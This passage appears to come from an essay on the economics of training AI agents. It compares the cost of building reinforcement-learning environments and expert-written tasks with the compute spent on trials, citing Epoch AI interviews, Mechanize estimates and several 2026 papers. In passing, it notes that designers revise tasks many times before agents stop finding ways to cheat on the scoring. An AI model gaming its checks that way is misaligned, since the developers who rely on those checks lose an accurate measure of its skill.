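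Observer selection is a more basic problem. As Ngo pointed out, people would find intelligence in their own past however rarely it evolves. Earth's one success therefore doesn't show how often other runs would fail. If intelligence appears on only one in a trillion planets like Earth, one rerun of Earth's evolution would almost certainly fail to produce it, and success would take about a trillion runs on average, or $10^{53}$ calculations.

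Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence less affected by this selection, such as abilities that evolved more than once. Crows and octopuses both became clever, although their last common ancestor was probably a simple worm-like animal. This suggests that getting from such an animal to a crow's intelligence isn't extraordinarily hard. But that ancestor's nervous system may have been a lucky accident, and so may the last step to human intelligence. How much the evidence weakens the objection also depends on unsettled questions about what people can infer from their own existence.

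### What environments and experts cost

Developers today pay for both trials and design. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training environments. Most of them quoted $200 to $2,000 for a task and its scoring, and up to $20,000 in rare cases for complex software work. A detailed copy of a product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much. SemiAnalysis, a research company, reports that simpler copies of websites cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

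Much of the price goes to quality control, since designers have to revise a task many times before agents stop finding ways to cheat. They also have to get the difficulty right. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of attempts at first, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds in about 70%. At that rate, each attempt still gives 0.88 bits, so the likely reason for dropping the task is that the model has little room left to improve on it.

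The compute for one task may cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of $2,400 from Mechanize, which sells environments and so has an interest in persuading developers to pay for good ones. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize assumes about 100,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. Five rounds of 64 attempts would then cost $480. Mechanize appears to reach $2,400 by assuming that attempts will become five times as long within a year. A post on Redwood Research's blog suggested $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task, and a commenter thought this was 10 to 100 times too low. These estimates vary too much for precise budgeting, but a faulty check in a $200 task could easily waste more in compute than the task cost.

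Total spending also goes mostly to compute. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. The two figures are for different companies, and the compute figure covers more than reward training.

Automation has made some environments very cheap to produce. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) generated 1,118 environments for agents that operate apps through the screen for $302, or 27 cents each. About 83% passed the system's own checks, and the researchers kept the rest too. *Environment Duels* (2026) puts the cost of 200 environments at about $4,000, or $20 each. In *Tev* (2026), coding agents wrote programs that can each generate many environments. Each new environment then takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time and no language model calls.

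Models can also design parts of an environment cheaply. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model designed observations and rewards for five simulated control tasks. Together, the experiments cost about $42 in model fees and took 36 hours on one graphics processor.

These figures leave out the researchers' own time, and low prices don't guarantee quality. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained of many useless environments made from buggy copies of websites. The figures also don't show that expert-written tasks have become cheaper. Automation has reduced the cost of producing more environments, but someone still has to know which skills matter and whether the checks measure them. As generation gets cheaper, trials take a larger share of the budget. In the main experiment in *Environment Duels*, models designed environments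 and tried to solve them, and solving accounted for about 85% of the estimated $5,400 cost.

### When design pays

Design is most valuable when trials are slow or dangerous. An agent that practises month-long projects and gets one pass-or-fail result for each receives at most 12 bits of feedback a year per copy. Running more copies helps in a simulator, but it multiplies the cost if each project needs real staff and equipment. A robot that could injure someone can't safely learn by making its worst mistakes, so designers have to rule those out in advance.

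Design also makes more sense when there are only a few deployments. An engineer can measure one warehouse, mark the dangerous areas and write a reward for its shelves. Repeating this for 10,000 different warehouses would take far more labour, while a developer could spread the cost of training one general agent across all of them.

Design has longer to pay for itself when tasks stay the same. *EnvOpt* (2026) shows this for agents already in use. Its method automatically reorganises shared workspaces, such as a company's documents and messages. On one set of tasks, it cut the cost of running a small Claude model by 73% and raised the model's success rate. The same reorganised workspace cut a larger model's cost by 68%. If each task had cost $1 and the reorganisation cost $1,000, a 73% saving would cover that after about 1,400 tasks. A company that changed its systems every few weeks might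 never run that many tasks between changes.

More trials are usually the better choice when a simulator or an automatic check makes them cheap, the task changes often, or one agent has to work in many settings. Hand-built help can also be the worse choice if it limits how well the agent can eventually perform, even when it saves time at first. But extra trials help only if some attempts succeed or the agent can learn from its failures. At ten cents an attempt, opening the 20-press lock by random guessing would cost about $105,000 on average, and a 30-press lock would cost about $107 million.
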